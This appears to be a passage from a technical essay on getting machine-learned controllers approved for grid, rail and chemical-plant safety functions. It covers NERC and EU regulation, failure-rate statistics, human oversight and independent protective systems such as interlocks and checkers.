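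A scheme can avoid both tests if the reliability coordinator designates it "limited impact". The designation means that the scheme could not cause or contribute to cascading, instability or voltage collapse on the wider grid, either by operating when it shouldn't or by failing to operate when it should.

Whether a learned voltage controller needs this approval depends on how much of the network it measures and controls. NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme excludes controllers that adjust a transformer using only measurements from the same station. A controller that reads many points on the network and adjusts several devices does not fit that exclusion, and it could count as a remedial action scheme if it responds to predetermined grid conditions.

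### Could a learned controller pass?

None of the standard's nine requirements mentions machine learning or calls for a person to approve a scheme's actions as they happen. The difficulty comes from what the owner has to explain.

The owner must describe the conditions the scheme responds to, the actions it takes, and the logic and settings connecting them. The reliability coordinator then checks that the logic matches conditions with appropriate actions. In the two-line example, each line is either in service or out, so there are four combinations to check. A learned controller with 40 on/off inputs would have 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. A thousand computers, each simulating one combination per second, would need about 35 years to try them all. Real inputs such as voltage vary continuously, which makes an exhaustive check impossible.

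Because the reviewer cannot work out the controller's logic from its parameters, approval would have to depend on a sample of simulated cases and an argument that the sample represents the grid. PRC-012 does not specify a sample size or an acceptable error rate.

The failure tests also cover only component malfunctions, but a learned model can give a harmful output when every component is working. A careful reviewer could treat the model itself as a component and assume that it might issue any command available to it. Suppose a controller can disconnect at most 200 megawatts of demand. If studies show that the grid stays stable when the controller disconnects all 200 megawatts at the wrong moment, and also when it fails to disconnect any at the right moment, the reviewer can rule out a wider collapse without understanding the model's internal logic. Some customers could still lose power unnecessarily.

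This makes limited impact the most plausible route. One of NERC's examples is a scheme that disconnects customers to stop voltage collapsing within a contained area. A learned controller for the same job could qualify if studies confirmed that its mistakes would affect only that area.

The requirement to analyse each operation would need some interpretation for a learned controller, because the owner has to determine whether the scheme "responded as designed" and the designers specified a reward rather than a response. The designers could set a substitute test in advance, such as requiring the controller to restore voltage within a stated time and disconnect at most 10% more load than a conventional calculation would have required. The owner has 120 days for the analysis, which is enough time to run that calculation.

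Retraining would also be difficult, because any change to a scheme's logic beyond correcting an error counts as a functional modification and needs a new review. A controller that kept learning in service could therefore not keep its approval. In principle, a learned controller could pass review if its parameters were fixed, its task was narrow and the damage it could do was limited. A controller that devised new responses across a whole region would be much harder to approve.

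### Research on learned emergency control

PNNL's HADREC project (High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control) works on emergencies that leave operators no time to decide. After a fault, voltage sometimes stays low because motors draw heavy current as they recover. Disconnecting some customers quickly can prevent a wider collapse, but disconnecting too many causes a needless blackout. Conventional schemes use triggers that engineers set for a few expected situations. PNNL instead trained a controller in a simulator, rewarding it for restoring voltage and penalizing it for disconnecting demand.

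Researchers tested this kind of controller on standard simulated networks with 39 and 300 buses, the points where lines and equipment connect. One comparison was with model predictive control, a conventional method that repeatedly simulates the grid's next few seconds to search for the best action. The learned controller could choose an action faster because its heavy computation had been done during training.

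These results support the claim about speed. They are weaker evidence of safety, because models of real interconnected grids have many thousands of buses and a simulator contains only the faults and equipment behaviour that its builders put in. A company would probably want to record such a controller's outputs for a long period, without using them, before letting it act on a real grid. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) describes a grid that uses machine learning with human expertise in the loop.

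### Does a person in charge make the grid safer?

The case for human authority is usually left implicit. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. A learned controller will sometimes recommend something harmful.
2. The control-room operator can recognise a harmful recommendation.
3. The operator has time to do so.
4. The operator will then reject it.
5. The harm that the operator prevents outweighs the harm from rejecting good recommendations.

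Few people would dispute that controllers make mistakes. The premise about time holds for planning next week's outages, but not for a voltage collapse that takes seconds. The other three premises depend on how people behave around automation.

#### Recognising a bad recommendation

Operators can lose track of the state of the grid without knowing it. In August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint task force of the two governments found that alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stopped working that afternoon. The control-room operators did not realise this for more than an hour, and they did not understand what was happening as their lines went out of service. They had full authority to act throughout but did not know that they needed to. The software was conventional, but the lesson applies equally to a learned model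 that summarises the grid for its operators.

Too much information can have the same effect. Cassiadoro and colleagues noted that a major disturbance can set off hundreds or even thousands of alarms and overwhelm the staff who have to interpret them. This is a good argument for using AI to sort alarms, but it also means that operators will depend on the AI most during major disturbances, when they are least able to check its work.

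One reply is to give them evidence from another source. Researchers at PNNL have designed AI agents that run a conventional simulation of the action they recommend, as Khuhro described. The simulation can show that the action would overload a line. But it isn't fully independent of the agent, because out-of-date measurements would make both unreliable. PNNL's speaker on the panel warned that out-of-date data could lead to invalid answers and potentially to cascading failures.

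#### Rejecting it

Automation bias weakens the assumption that operators will act on problems they are able to notice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave two groups of students a simulated flight task. Both groups had instruments showing the same information, but one also had an automated aid that prompted them when something needed attention. When the aid failed to give a prompt, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. These figures do not apply directly to certified grid operators, who have far more training, but they show how large the effect can be.

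Approval can also become a habit. Cassiadoro and colleagues pointed out that repetitive tasks are boring, which lowers attention and raises the risk of error. In CAISO's outage reviews, the problem is volume. Staff receive more than 700 new requests a day, and reviewing outages takes roughly 40 hours of analysts' time across teams, or about three and a half minutes per request. The AI agents now analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, before the reviewers start work.

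The arrangement could be safer than before if reviewers use the time saved to study the difficult requests, or less safe if they skim a list in which nearly every entry turns out to be fine. Khuhro reports the system's speed but not how often reviewers overrule it or how many of its errors they miss. Those two figures would show whether the reviewers' final authority has any effect.

#### Rejecting good advice

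Operators also mistakenly reject good recommendations. In an invented example, an operator reviews 1,000 recommendations, stops 8 of the 10 bad ones and rejects 50 of the 990 good ones. If rejecting a good recommendation does a tenth as much harm as carrying out a bad one, the operator prevents 8 units of harm and causes 5, a modest gain.

Now suppose that a better controller makes only 2 wrong recommendations in 1,000, and that the operator catches the same share of them and rejects good ones at the same rate. The operator then prevents less than 2 units of harm but still causes about 5. The case for having an operator approve every action therefore weakens as the controller improves, unless the operator also gets better at telling good advice from bad. The case stays strong where one bad action could black out a region, because catching an error there prevents far more harm.

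#### Training and handing back control

Training is the grid industry's main answer to these problems. Under PER-005, organisations responsible for the most critical operating limits must give their operators emergency training on simulators. Another NERC standard, PER-006, covers training for relevant staff on protection systems and remedial action schemes. Staff who know what the automatic equipment will do are less likely to misread its actions or work against them.

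An instructor can teach the rule behind a conventional scheme, but trainees would have to learn a machine-learned controller's behavior from many simulated cases, including some in which it fails. This should help them with failures that resemble the simulated ones, though they cannot rehearse a failure that nobody has thought of.

Another answer is for the controller to hand back control when conditions move outside its scope of use. Operations staff tend to insist on something like this. Drawing on decades of control-room experience, Cassiadoro and colleagues wrote that staff will not accept a tool unless, among other things, they can take manual control when it malfunctions.

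Handing control to a person is also risky, because the conditions a controller cannot handle are often the ones people find hardest too. Cassiadoro and colleagues observed that some high-impact tasks are so rare that an operator may go a whole career without performing one, yet must still be competent to do it. A learned controller that handled every ordinary disturbance would leave operators with even less practice.

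The controller must also detect when it is outside its scope, early enough for an operator to take over. If it can't do so in time, it should hand over to a conventional automatic scheme. Engineers have already reviewed how that scheme responds, and the operator can take charge once the grid is steady.

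## How low a failure rate must be shown

Safety standards limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously. For the worst accidents the limit is about one failure in a billion hours, which is far too rare to confirm by testing. Engineers have long dealt with this problem in conventional software by controlling how programmers write and check the code. That approach is harder to apply to a learned controller, because no programmer wrote the rule it follows.

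### The numerical targets

For a safety function that works continuously, IEC 61508 sets these bands of failure rates:

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Fewer than one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |

A separate scale applies to functions that act once a year or less, as many emergency interlocks do. It is based on the chance that the function fails when needed.

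European railways also have two thresholds in binding law, which the European Commission added to Regulation 402/2013 in 2015:

- **Catastrophic accident**, which typically affects many people and kills several: at most one failure in a billion operating hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).
- **Critical accident**, which typically affects very few people and kills at least one: at most one failure in ten million operating hours (10⁻⁷ per hour).

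The thresholds apply when a failure could lead directly to an accident, without anything else going wrong first. If a misread red signal could by itself cause a collision between two full passenger trains, the stricter threshold applies. If automatic train protection would still stop the train, the company may be able to justify a less demanding target for the signal reader.

A company that meets the threshold does not have to reduce the risk further, provided it also controls design and software faults and records the conditions for safe use. The thresholds exist mainly so that a risk assessment accepted in one EU country counts in the others, according to ERA's non-binding *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)* (Jovicic, 2017). A country can demand more only through a formal national rule, and only to preserve its existing level of safety.

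### Three ways to accept a risk

A railway company can avoid these numbers if it relies on a code of practice or a comparison with an existing system instead of estimating the risk explicitly. Regulation 402/2013 lets the company choose, and the independent assessor may not impose a method.

A hazard needs no further analysis if a relevant code of practice covers it. The code must be widely recognised in the railway sector, or the company must be able to justify it to the assessor.

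An existing system can serve as the "reference system" for a comparison only if it has similar functions and interfaces to the new one, works in similar conditions and would still gain approval today. Where the two differ, the company must show that the new system is at least as safe.

An explicit estimate can be numerical, qualitative or both. It must be accurate enough to support a decision, and small changes in its assumptions must not significantly change the resulting requirements.

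Applicants will probably have to use explicit estimation for a learned signal reader, and the first applicant will have the most work to do. Once one such system has a good record in service, later companies can compare theirs with it, if their lines and trains are similar enough.

French decrees on the national and local railways also require that a new or modified system not make the railway as a whole less safe. EPSF calls this non-regression and describes it as the fundamental principle of railway safety. The rule is often known as GAME, from the French for "globally at least equivalent". In an explicit estimate, engineers apply it hazard by hazard, checking each against a maximum rate that depends on how severe the accident could be.

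Under Regulation 402/2013, a company may use a less demanding figure than the two thresholds if it can show that the country's existing level of safety will be maintained.

### What the number covers

Electronic equipment fails in two ways. Random failures happen when components break or wear out, and engineers can estimate how often from data on similar parts. Systematic failures come from faults in the design or software, and they happen again whenever the same conditions arise.

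According to Jovicic, the numerical thresholds apply only to random hardware failures. Rail standards treat software faults as impossible to quantify, so each SIL comes with methods for specifying, writing and checking the code. Developers of a conventional SIL 4 program have to follow the SIL 4 methods, but they don't have to show that the program fails less than once in a billion hours.

A learned signal reader that misreads a signal in low winter sun will probably misread it again in the same light, which fits the Regulation's definition of a systematic failure. On a literal reading, the threshold would then cover only the computer that runs the model, and the company would justify the model itself by how it was developed.

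Rail has no accepted development methods for learned models. The 2023 European standard for railway software, EN 50716, lists AI as "not recommended", as Gabler and Hiremath noted in *Missing the Mark*, a 2024 paper from an Australian consultancy. EPSF's maximum probability for each dangerous output would instead limit how often the model itself may fail, but EPSF left open how many tests would be enough to show that a model meets that limit.

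### What a test without failures can show

Part of the answer is a short calculation. Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of λ (lambda) per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is:

P(no failure) = e^(−λT)

When λT equals 3, this chance is about 5%. A controller with a failure rate above 3/T would therefore get through the test less than 5% of the time. If it does get through, the company can say with 95% confidence that:

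failure rate ≤ 3 / T

*The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* (Braband and Schäbe, 2022) gives the same rule for separate decisions. After *n* correct decisions and no wrong ones, the bound on the error probability is 3/*n*.

A failure-free trial of 840 hours, as long as one that a learned controller completed at a chemical plant, supports a bound of about 0.0036 failures per hour, or one in 280 hours. Lower rates take much longer to show:

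| Rate to be shown | Hours without failure | One system running nonstop | 100 trains, 5,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 7 months |
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 60 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 6,000 years |

These tests are the shortest possible because they assume no failures. A single failure raises the bound from 3/T to about 4.7/T, so the company needs over 50% more hours to show the same failure rate. If it retrains the model to remove the error, the result is a different model, and strictly speaking the count of hours restarts from zero.

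### The classic papers

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot practically demonstrate very low failure rates in conventional software. They considered an aircraft computer allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers would wait on average over a million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

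Developers usually fix the faults they find, so a program should improve during testing. Statisticians can extrapolate that improvement to predict the failure rate after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to fix 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Retraining a learned model after each error is a similar cycle, but the new training may also spoil something the model used to get right.

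Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem through Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. If the assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then after T hours without failure:

chance of *t* more hours without failure = T / (T + *t*)

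After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only one in two. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that it is often impossible to demonstrate that software meets the most demanding requirements, though it may well meet them.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508, the main standard, highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, but another part states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

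### Ways around the limit

**Larger fleets.** Ten thousand trains would accumulate hours a hundred times faster than one hundred, and could support a claim of one failure in ten million hours within seven months. But the hours can be combined only if every train runs the same model in comparable conditions and someone notices every failure. The surroundings must also stay the same, which Braband and Schäbe listed as a minimum requirement. A fleet of 100 trains could hardly meet this requirement for the 60 years it needs, because the railway would replace its signals and cameras, and probably the model, long before then.

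Butler and Finelli accepted that testing could work for a slow system if the simulator is fast. If a system makes one decision a day and the simulator can check ten a second, the test takes only about 1.3 years. Computing has since become cheap enough to extend this to faster systems. Ten thousand computers, each simulating a train at 1,000 times real speed, can cover three billion hours in less than two weeks.

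That would establish the failure rate only in the simulator. Suppose that a real train spends one hour in a million in conditions that the simulator leaves out, and that the model fails once in every 100 hours of such conditions. These invented figures give one failure in 100 million hours, ten times the strictest threshold, and no number of simulated hours would reveal it. Making new test cases from old recordings has a similar limit. As Braband and Schäbe pointed out, resampling the same data does not really enlarge the sample. Recombining parts of different recordings can produce new cases, but they still have to resemble what the train will meet.

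An assessor usually starts with some evidence from the design, the development process and the record of similar products. Conservative Bayesian methods require the assessor to state only a partial belief based on this evidence, and they use the most pessimistic assumption about whatever that belief leaves unspecified.

For example, an assessor may be 90% confident before the test that the failure rate is negligible. The method then assumes that, in the other 10% of cases, the rate is only just above the target, where a test is least likely to expose it. After T hours without failure:

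confidence that the target is met = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−target × T))

This reaches 95% when the target multiplied by T is about 0.75, compared with 3 for the simple test. The 100 trains would then need 15 years to show a rate of one failure per ten million hours, and 1,500 years to show one per billion hours. An assessor who began 95% confident would need no test, so most of the claim depends on the initial belief.

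That belief may lack good grounds. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) said that the expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents are "so often wrong", and not because of bad faith. The grounds are weaker still for learned controllers, because few similar systems have a record in service.

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input without testing. Johnson and Butler warned in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are practical only if engineers design the system with proof in mind. Some properties of a learned controller are well suited to proof. For example, a company might prove that a valve controller never opens the valve beyond 80% while the pressure reading is above a limit, whatever the other inputs. It is much harder to specify what to prove about a system that reads railway signals, because nobody has a mathematical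 definition of all the images that show a red signal. A proof also assumes that the sensor readings are accurate.

### Errors that occur together

Another way to reach a very low failure rate is to combine several systems. Three programs written by separate teams can vote on each output, so an error in one does no harm unless a second is wrong at the same moment. Butler and Finelli considered a case where each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. The three together would fail about once in 100 million hours if their failures were independent, but could fail as often as once in 100 hours if they were not.

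Experiments suggest that separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. In the best-known one, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than chance would explain. Learned models trained on the same images are unlikely to do better, because they will tend to fail on the same images. A company can't easily check for independence either, because if two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably show no shared failure.

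Independence matters just as much within a single model. Gabler and Hiremath suggested a performance target for a camera that reads trackside marker boards. In any third of a second, it should have at most a 0.001% chance of missing a board that is in view. Suppose a board stays in view for five seconds, or 15 such intervals. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the board in all 15 is 10⁻⁷⁵. If they all have the same cause, such as mud on the board, the chance is 10⁻⁵, and a train that passes 20 boards an hour would miss one about every 5,000 hours.

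The truth is somewhere between these figures, and the target does not say where. Regulation 402/2013 requires an explicit estimate to be stable under minor changes in its assumptions, so a company would struggle to defend one that rests on independent errors. It would do better to count missed boards than missed images. (Gabler and Hiremath converted their target into an hourly rate that looks compatible with SIL 4, but they divided by the number of intervals in an hour where they should have multiplied.)

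### Do numerical targets suit learned controllers?

Engineers argued about numerical targets well before machine learning. Under IEC 61508, which appeared in the late 1990s, they quantify risk and reduce it to an acceptable level. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, contrasted this with the older practice of finding everything that could go dangerously wrong and fixing it.

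A learned controller cannot easily follow the older practice. Validation tests usually find inputs that it gets wrong, and retraining may not fix them all. Braband, of the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, asked whether a company may put a safety-critical system into service when it knows of such inputs. The company could exclude them and similar inputs from the scope of use, or it could require a test with no errors, but that standard would no longer hold after the first error in service. They concluded that companies will probably have to tolerate some wrong decisions and so need an acceptable rate for them.

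Braband and Schäbe would therefore keep the present system. A company would set the SIL in the usual way, from the harm a failure could do, and allot part of the permitted failure rate to the model's wrong decisions. They considered only models that stay fixed after training. For low levels such as SIL 1, testing or experience in service could provide the evidence. The table of test hours supports this, since 100 trains could accumulate the hours needed for the upper limit of SIL 1 in seven months. Japan's plant guidelines set the same limit, barring learned models from SIL 2 and above.

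For higher SILs, Braband and Schäbe wanted an analytical model, a mathematical description of how the data arise that lets engineers derive an error rate. Such a model is more realistic for a pressure sensor, whose behaviour follows known physics, than for a camera in changing weather. They also thought that neural networks might be harder to justify than simpler learning methods with provable properties. They gave no worked example for a higher SIL, so their proposal remains a research programme for the most critical functions.

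Gabler and Hiremath also kept the traditional targets but doubted they were enough. Statistics on past deaths and injuries cannot predict the risk of a technology with no history, and hardware failure rates leave out a model's wrong decisions. They wanted extra performance indicators that a company can measure before approval and monitor afterwards. In one example, a learned route-setting program should send an unsafe request less than once in 1,000 hours. Testers could confirm that with 3,000 failure-free hours, about four months of continuous running. This rate is tolerable only because the interlocking, which checks that routes do not conflict, should reject the unsafe request.

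The two papers disagree most on whether a learned model can meet existing software standards. Braband and Schäbe expected it to do so easily, because the code that runs a neural network only carries out a fairly simple formula. Gabler and Hiremath thought it could not, because the rail standard requires source code that people can read, understand and test. Each view is right about part of the system. An engineer can read the code, but the model's behaviour comes from its parameters, and no existing clause says how to inspect those. Applying the current standards to the code is sensible, but the parameters are the main source of dangerous errors, and only the failure-rate evidence covers them.

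### Is the human driver the fair comparison?

Human drivers also misread signals, and nobody requires them to show that they do so less than once in a billion hours. The European Commission's thresholds don't cover drivers, because its definition of a technical system excludes human operators and their actions. If a camera takes over signal reading from a driver, it seems reasonable to require only that it make fewer dangerous mistakes than the driver did.

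This makes testing much easier. Suppose drivers on a network misread a red signal once in every 100,000 hours of driving (an invented rate). A company could show that a camera is no worse by running it for 300,000 hours without a failure. That would take 100 trains seven months, whereas showing that the camera meets the strictest threshold would take them 6,000 years.

Even this test is hard to pass. A camera as good as the drivers would have only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 hours without an error. To have a 90% chance, it would need an error rate nearly 30 times lower than theirs. A longer test that allows a few errors would give a camera that is only somewhat better than the drivers a fairer chance of passing.

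Under Regulation 402/2013, a company could try to present the train with its driver as the reference system, but it would have to explain why a camera and a person have similar interfaces with the rest of the train. The regulation's provision for less demanding targets looks more promising, because it only requires the company to show that the existing level of safety will be maintained.

A company that wants a camera to read signals in place of the driver must count everything the driver contributes to safety. A driver also notices smoke, hears unfamiliar noises and calls the signaller when something looks wrong. If the camera replaces only the signal reading, the railway loses these other safeguards, and a lower error rate on signals may not make up for the loss. The present system also includes any train protection that catches drivers' mistakes. A company that compares its camera with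 drivers who have that backup, and then removes the backup, has not shown non-regression.

The camera can also create new hazards. Gabler and Hiremath described an obstacle detector that stops the train when nothing is there. Stopping is usually safe, but may not be in a tunnel, on a viaduct, or on a slope too steep for a heavy freight train to restart. Drivers' records on missed signals contain no data to compare with that risk.

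Drivers' lapses vary from person to person, but every copy of a model is likely to misread the same signal in the same light. Two systems with the same average error rate can therefore pose very different risks at a particular junction, so the company has to check the worst locations as well as the average.

The comparison is most favourable where existing protection is weakest. Gabler and Hiremath imagined a simple railway where drivers rely on written orders and trackside markers. A camera that stopped the train before a wrongly set junction might improve safety there whatever its exact failure rate, as long as the driver stayed in charge and did not come to depend on it.

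A model that would replace equipment should be compared with that equipment, not with a driver. An interlocking normally has to meet SIL 4, and Gabler and Hiremath knew of none that used AI. A company that wanted to install a machine-learned interlocking would have to show that it was as safe as the existing equipment, and could not cite human error to justify a weaker target.

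## Independent protection around a learned controller

Companies usually meet these targets by keeping the learned model out of the safety function. The model runs the process, and conventional equipment prevents an accident when the model is wrong. The company then has to show that this equipment is reliable, which engineers know how to do, and it needs much less evidence about the model.

### Limits, checkers and separate systems

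The simplest protection is a limit on the controller's outputs. On the distillation column, a few lines of conventional code between the model and the steam valve could keep the opening between 20% and 80% and let it move by at most two percentage points a minute. The code is easy to verify because it ignores the state of the column, but it therefore stops only commands that would be wrong whatever that state is. An opening of 70% is within the limits but dangerous if the cooling water has failed and the vapour cannot condense.

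A checker reads the state of the plant as well as the command. It might use the pressure and the cooling flow to predict the pressure five minutes ahead, and switch the valve to a conventional controller if the prediction is too high. This catches the 70% command, but engineers must now make sure the checker correctly calculates how the column behaves.

A wholly separate system, such as the column's steam interlock with its own pressure sensor and shut-off valve, operates without input from the model. Automatic train protection works similarly on railways, braking the train if it goes too fast or too far. Such systems are the easiest to defend as independent, but they act late and usually stop everything.

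### How Japan's guidelines give credit for protection

The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes calls both limits and checkers an "external safety mechanism", meaning software or hardware that monitors the model's output and restricts or overwrites it. It puts interlocks and alarm systems that work regardless of the model in a separate category.

The two kinds of protection are counted at different steps. The company considers an interlock when it grades the harm that a wrong output could do. If the interlock rules out injury and direct damage, the model's safety level can fall to 0. The council gives the example of a model that tracks wear on equipment that already has a separate sensor for malfunctions, so the model only has to help plan maintenance.

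An external safety mechanism counts after the company has found its level in the table of harm and human involvement. It lowers the level by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1, on three conditions:

- the table gave a level, not an instruction to carry out a full SIL assessment
- the mechanism operates at all times
- engineers designed it on the basis of a SIL assessment, using conventional methods such as those in IEC 61508

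The last condition rules out a second learned model as the guard. As of 2021, the council also saw no reliable way to improve safety by combining models, so it assesses voting models together, as one model.

If a full assessment would put the model at SIL 2 or above, which the guidelines forbid, the company has to restart the procedure with a new design. The council based this ban on the state of international discussions in March 2021 and said it would update the guidelines as those discussions progressed.

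Adding an interlock can lower the SIL required of the model. Suppose a risk study finds that the protection against a fatal overpressure may fail at most once in 500 times it is needed. That is within SIL 2, which for rarely used functions runs from one failure in 100 demands to one in 1,000. A model could not provide that protection. If the company installs an interlock that fails once in 200 demands, the rest of the system only has to reduce dangerous events by a factor of 2.5 (500/200). SIL 1 starts at a factor of 10, so the model needs no SIL and gets level 0.2. This calculation is valid only if the interlock and the model fail independently.

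A model at the council's level 1 has not thereby achieved SIL 1. For that, the company must also conform to IEC 61508.

### What the functional-safety standards say about AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508's software part lists AI as a technique for correcting faults. It makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and rates it "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards, the same threshold the Japanese council set. The entry predates most modern machine learning and does not cover models that perform the safety function themselves.

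The railway software standard EN 50716, published by the European electrotechnical standards body CENELEC as *Railway Applications* (2023), explicitly rates machine learning "not recommended" at all four safety integrity levels (SILs). A developer may still use it but must record the reasons, and the independent assessor may accept them. The assessor must accept the standard's approved combinations of techniques if the developer applied them correctly, but none of these includes machine learning.

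An annex gives CENELEC's reasons. It names four problems that neither existing techniques nor those under development can yet be relied on to solve:

- making sure that the training data are complete and accurate enough
- verifying trained software whose structure nobody can analyse
- confirming that the model has learned the right function
- preventing small changes to an input from changing the answer completely

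The standard makes no recommendation for or against machine learning at Basic Integrity, a grade below SIL 1. At every SIL, it recommends a "safety bag", a separate monitor that keeps the main program's actions safe even when they are not correct. A developer who wants to use a model therefore has a strong reason to give the safety function to conventional software and keep the model at Basic Integrity.

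This is unlikely to change soon. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment circulated in April, would add guidance on AI but no new technical requirements. CENELEC says one of its aims is to acknowledge the potential of AI in areas that are not safety-critical. The listed publication date is April 2027.

The international bodies ISO and IEC have gone further into how a company might use AI, but in a technical report, which sets no requirements. *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (ISO and IEC, 2024), usually called TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function as well as conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. According to the report, it is possible to show that a model meets the existing standards if it rests on well-understood science, but this is hard if the model is neither transparent nor complete. The report also warns that a model which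 keeps learning moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

A successor, TS 22440, is in preparation as a technical specification, which can contain requirements. It keeps both approaches, according to BSI's notice on its guidance part. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when voting on it closed in April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's project page.

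### What train protection takes off a driverless train

Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, has worked out how much a driverless train could rely on existing equipment for safety. Foreste, Viacava and colleagues (2025) wrote the analysis, *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, for a consortium that includes Hitachi, Siemens, Alstom and several national railways. It is a research report with no legal force. It sets a reliability requirement for each function, whatever technology performs it, and does not specify which functions would use machine learning.

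The team asked what would happen if each output of each function were missing, wrong, early, late or produced when it should not be. If the failure could kill, the team started from the legal threshold for a catastrophic or critical accident. It then looked for barriers outside the automatic system and relaxed the limit accordingly. If a barrier stops 99 dangerous failures in 100, for example, the function may fail 100 times as often. Some barriers are technical, others depend on staff, and a few are physical. A train without its holding brake, for instance, rolls away only if the track slopes.

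Converting the final failure rates with the report's own scale gives these grades for the 39 functions:

| Grade | Driving the train | Replacing the driver's and attendant's reactions | Route and train data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | Start door opening | Decide which coupled unit leads; monitor system status; emulate the driver's actions | Acquire track-segment data; match data to the route |
| SIL 3 | None | Switch off the driver-activity check; inhibit sanding | None |
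| SIL 2 | Check departure conditions; determine module state; regulate traction and braking; request holding brake | Choose a considered reaction to an incident; monitor doors and platform gap; monitor incidents affecting passengers; monitor the track-circuit aid; start coupling | Report incidents |
| SIL 1 | Keep to the timetable and save energy; compute speed and acceleration | Sound and supervise the horn; determine module state; manage supervision orders | Acquire train parameters; acquire journey data |
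| Basic Integrity | Control initial traction; manage low adhesion; supervise the service brake; stop at the exact place; acquire train data | Monitor fire alarm; monitor passenger alarm; determine running direction; manage the mission | None |
| No safety impact | Determine maximum speed; detect the final stopping point | Monitor onboard multimedia | Determine module state; acquire mission data |

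Train protection reduced the safety requirements most for the functions that manage speed. The European Train Control System supervises speed independently and brakes if the train exceeds the limit. With that barrier in place, the function that sets the maximum speed has no safety impact, and the one that computes the running speed needs only SIL 1. Without it, the function that sets the maximum speed would seem to need SIL 4, because a train that takes a curve too fast can derail and kill many people.

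The benefit does not extend to everything the driving module does. Train protection can cut the traction, but the safety team was still asking whether any system would detect excessive traction force and trigger the cut. The function that regulates traction and braking stayed at SIL 2. The function that starts the door-opening sequence stayed at SIL 4, although existing interlocks keep the doors shut at speed. A further barrier, to stop doors opening where there is no platform, had only been proposed.

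The engineers had assumed that the whole driving module could be Basic Integrity, partly so that it would also work on trains with drivers, but these results put seven of its 14 functions above that level. Foreste and colleagues suggested documenting existing barriers, adding new ones, or having the processing module, which replaces the driver's reactions, supervise the dangerous outputs. The last option is a checker in the sense used above.

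Across all three modules, 18 functions need SIL 2 or above. If railways adopted the Japanese rule for plants, a learned model could not perform any of them. The grades are provisional because the designers have not yet confirmed the barriers. The analysis also assumes that every barrier is fully independent of the automatic system, and it leaves out perception (the cameras and other sensors that watch the track), where railways are most likely to want machine learning.

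### Outputs that a simple program can verify

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (Henon, 2025) applies this to perception, in a study that the French safety-software company CLEARSY carried out for the International Union of Railways. Developers train the model to give its result in a form that a conventional program can verify. The idea came from *Certified Control*, a 2021 paper on autonomous vehicles by Daniel Jackson and colleagues at MIT.

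In the study, the model looks at an image from a camera at the front of the train and proposes a path of free track. A conventional safety controller then takes three steps:

1. It searches an image from a second camera for rails, but only along the two lines that the model proposed.
2. It checks that the lines could be real rails: parallel, 1,435 millimetres apart, and with no impossible bends or slopes.
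3. It calculates the distance to the end of the path and passes that to the train. If a check fails, the distance is zero.

The second camera also guards against a faulty or misaligned one, because the path matches both images only if both cameras work.

CLEARSY trained the model on 650 images from a train-simulator game and reached an accuracy of about 90%. That would be far too low for a SIL 4 function, but the safety argument doesn't depend on the figure. Engineers have to show that the reported distance is never longer than the free track. For that, they can use conventional means to demonstrate that the geometry is right, the code implements it correctly and the computer runs the code reliably. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) concludes that safety relies solely on the safety controller. The model's mistakes would then cause delays,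 because the train slows down whenever the model fails to find a path that passes the checks.

The argument also requires that any path which passes the checks is free. Simple geometry suggests that an obstructed path can pass too, although Henon reasoned that only free track can look like two parallel lines the right distance apart. Suppose that the camera is 2.5 metres above the track and that a person half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall stands midway between the rails, 100 metres ahead. Because the rails are wider apart than the person, the camera can see both of them beyond the person, up to about 290 metres away, where the body starts to hide them. If the model proposed a path that long, a program that checks only the rails could therefore report nearly three times the true free distance.

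The program could also check the space between the rails, but it would no longer be simple because it would have to distinguish a person from ballast, weeds and shadows.

Distance is a further difficulty, as Henon acknowledged. The gap between the rails shrinks in the image in proportion to how far away they are:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × 1.435 / distance in metres

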